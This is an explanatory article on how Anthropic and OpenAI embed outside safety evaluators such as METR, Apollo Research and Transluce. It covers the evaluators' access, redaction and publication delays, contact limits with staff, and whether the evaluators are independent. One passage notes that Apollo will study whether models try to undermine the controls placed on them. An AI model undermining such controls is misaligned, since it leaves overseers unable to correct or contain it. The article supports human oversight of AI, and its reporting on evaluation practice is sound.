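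Redaction matters more in AI than in a field with established methods. An accountant who signs a company's books applies standards that other accountants know. Cotra argues that researchers cannot develop such standards for AI if they have to rely on private judgements, because they need to see the evidence to argue about what it means. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other specialists might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

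Critics also question METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Refusing payment solves neither problem. However, Gyges wrote in September, before METR published findings that were partly unwelcome to Anthropic. Those findings are evidence that the evaluators can disagree with the company in public, but not that they can make it change course.

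OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal tests. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

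| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, training data and test results, and some researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Information in narrow categories set in advance (October terms) | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
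| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether they think the redactions were justified | How redactions affected their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected their conclusions |

Evaluators have particular difficulty talking to staff at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that evaluators need to interview employees because "They tell you what you're missing." She also complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that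 it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which also bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours but makes it harder to report a concern that only one employee knows about.

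OpenAI can also delay the publication of findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for outside assessors give it time to fix problems before results are published. Security researchers commonly allow this, because publishing a flaw immediately could help an attacker. But if OpenAI is already using the model, a delay also leaves people outside the company exposed to a risk they have not heard about. The restriction on Transluce goes further, because its public report cannot include any results on internal-only models, whose risks outsiders have the least chance of discovering for themselves.

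Some of the four organisations have a more independent purpose than others. Mowshowitz considers all four good choices, but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also repeats a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire and Goodfire turned it down.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given the evaluators power to decide what risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors work for authorities that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can only publish its conclusions. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will see evidence that the public will not. But the committee is part of OpenAI's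 own governance, and the people who would bear the risk did not elect it.
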